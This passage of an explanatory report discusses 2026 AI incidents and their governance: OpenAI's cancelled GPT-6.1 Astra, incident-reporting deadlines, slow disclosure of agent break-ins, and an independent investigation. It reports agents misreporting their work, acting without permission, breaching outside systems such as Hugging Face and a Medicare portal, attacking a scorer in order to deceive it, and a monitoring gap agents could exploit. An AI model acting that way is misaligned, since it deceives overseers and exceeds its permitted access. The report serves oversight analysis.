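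While training was still paused, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, also describes the release as cancelled, not delayed. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

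An assessor would normally carry over part of GPT-6 Astra's record to its successor, assuming the new model was probably no worse. But OpenAI's tests showed that it was worse in the two areas that mattered most after the summer's incidents. No customers depended on the new model yet, and they could keep using the old one, so withdrawing the new one caused little disruption. OpenAI also acted before the model could harm any customers. The size of the decline isn't public, so it's unclear whether a less cautious company could reasonably have released the model with restrictions.

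On the same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that engineers use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new abilities emerge as models improve.

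A safety case would make a restart easier to judge if it included a prior, a target incident rate and the evidence connecting them, but a developer could write a long one without any of these. Regulators who adopt safety cases should ask developers to state in advance which test results would stop a run.

The next release came seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the model's hacking, biological and self-improvement abilities, its use inside the company and a form of deception. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a general approach, which is to isolate models during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely when staff use them, and protect against misuse at release. This approach covers more of a model's life than OpenAI's earlier monitoring, which left out the evaluations where the July incident began.

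### How soon outsiders find out

A regulator can revise its trust in a system only after learning about an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that reporting laws limit part of the delay between an incident and the regulator learning about it.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline for reporting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
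| New York | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | Now, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

These deadlines don't cover the time a developer takes to notice an incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face break-in and started when OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, more than three weeks after the break-in began. A 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 23 July. Neither limit would have made a difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Faster detection would have, since OpenAI's new monitors might have detected the break-in nine days sooner.

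Shorter deadlines matter more when a developer would otherwise stay silent and many customers use the same system. In the earlier example, an agent that had gone bad cost its owner a net $12,000 a week. A 15-day delay would cost each owner about $26,000, or about $26 million across a thousand owners. A developer that waits until the deadline doesn't bear most of that cost.

The definitions in these laws may do more than the deadlines to limit how well outsiders can revise their trust in a system. The three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met it. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Regulators can therefore receive no reports of the events most useful for predicting future harm.

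As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly required companies to report such break-outs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord in September, promising four layers of controls and audits. Prosecutors can't easily use the main federal anti-hacking law, because they have to prove that someone gained access intentionally, and it is unclear who that would be when an AI system acts by itself.

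Lawyers disagree about whether European Union rules required developers to report an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that they did, but that the rules may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta think the legal definition arguably didn't cover the break-in, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

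OpenAI reported the break-in to the Commission's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is too early to call the AI Office slow. The Commission did not gain its enforcement powers until 12 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and an investigation can be useful even if it begins after the developer has paused the work. A fair judgement depends on when the office learned enough to act, what it asked for and whether people remained at risk in the meantime.

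#### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company took a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

OpenAI's disclosure to the Australian government looks slow because warning someone requires much less certainty than suspending a system. If there is a 20% chance that an agent has breached a government website, the government should know, because a false warning might lead to a few days of unnecessary checks, while a real breach could expose more systems. OpenAI could have sent what it knew, labelled it as preliminary and corrected it later. Waiting for a complete account also prevented the government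 from checking the suspicion against its own logs.

Google took longer to tell the public about the break-ins by its Gemini model, disclosing them after nearly two months and only when a newspaper asked for comment. Unlike the delay in recognising the Hugging Face incident, a delay in disclosure doesn't show that the developer was slow to revise its own estimate of how far to trust the model. A company may privately lower its trust on the first day while everyone else still relies on the old estimate.

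BNN Bloomberg reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number came from a broad review that began after July, and regulators can't calculate an incident rate from it without knowing how much activity OpenAI searched and how many separate causes it found.

### What independent investigators could check

Outside investigators can correct a developer's account and tell regulators how much to trust its evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate. Forlini reports that the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their written reasoning. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

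METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Many news reports had said that the agents were looking for the answers. A developer that believed those reports might simply hide the answers better, but the findings give it reason to test whether its models also try to deceive other checks on their work.

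OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. That week covered most of the attack on Hugging Face but excluded the warning signs in May, the handling of the outage on 5 July, and the six days after 13 July in which agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore say much more about why the agents acted as they did than about why OpenAI took so long to notice. The main source on whether OpenAI under-reacted to early evidence is still the company's own account.

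Regulators can't count on such an investigation next time. GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation even after a serious incident, and don't require developers to share the lessons routinely with their competitors. GovAI would make these investigations compulsory and extend reporting to incidents during training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

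Fixes need independent checks too. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they had done earlier that year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg.

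Until someone does, an assessor should give the patches only partial credit. A hidden gap in monitoring would also make past weeks without incidents weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI's own tests that autumn provided another reason to check that a repair has reached the systems people use. They found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so users were still exposed eight months later.
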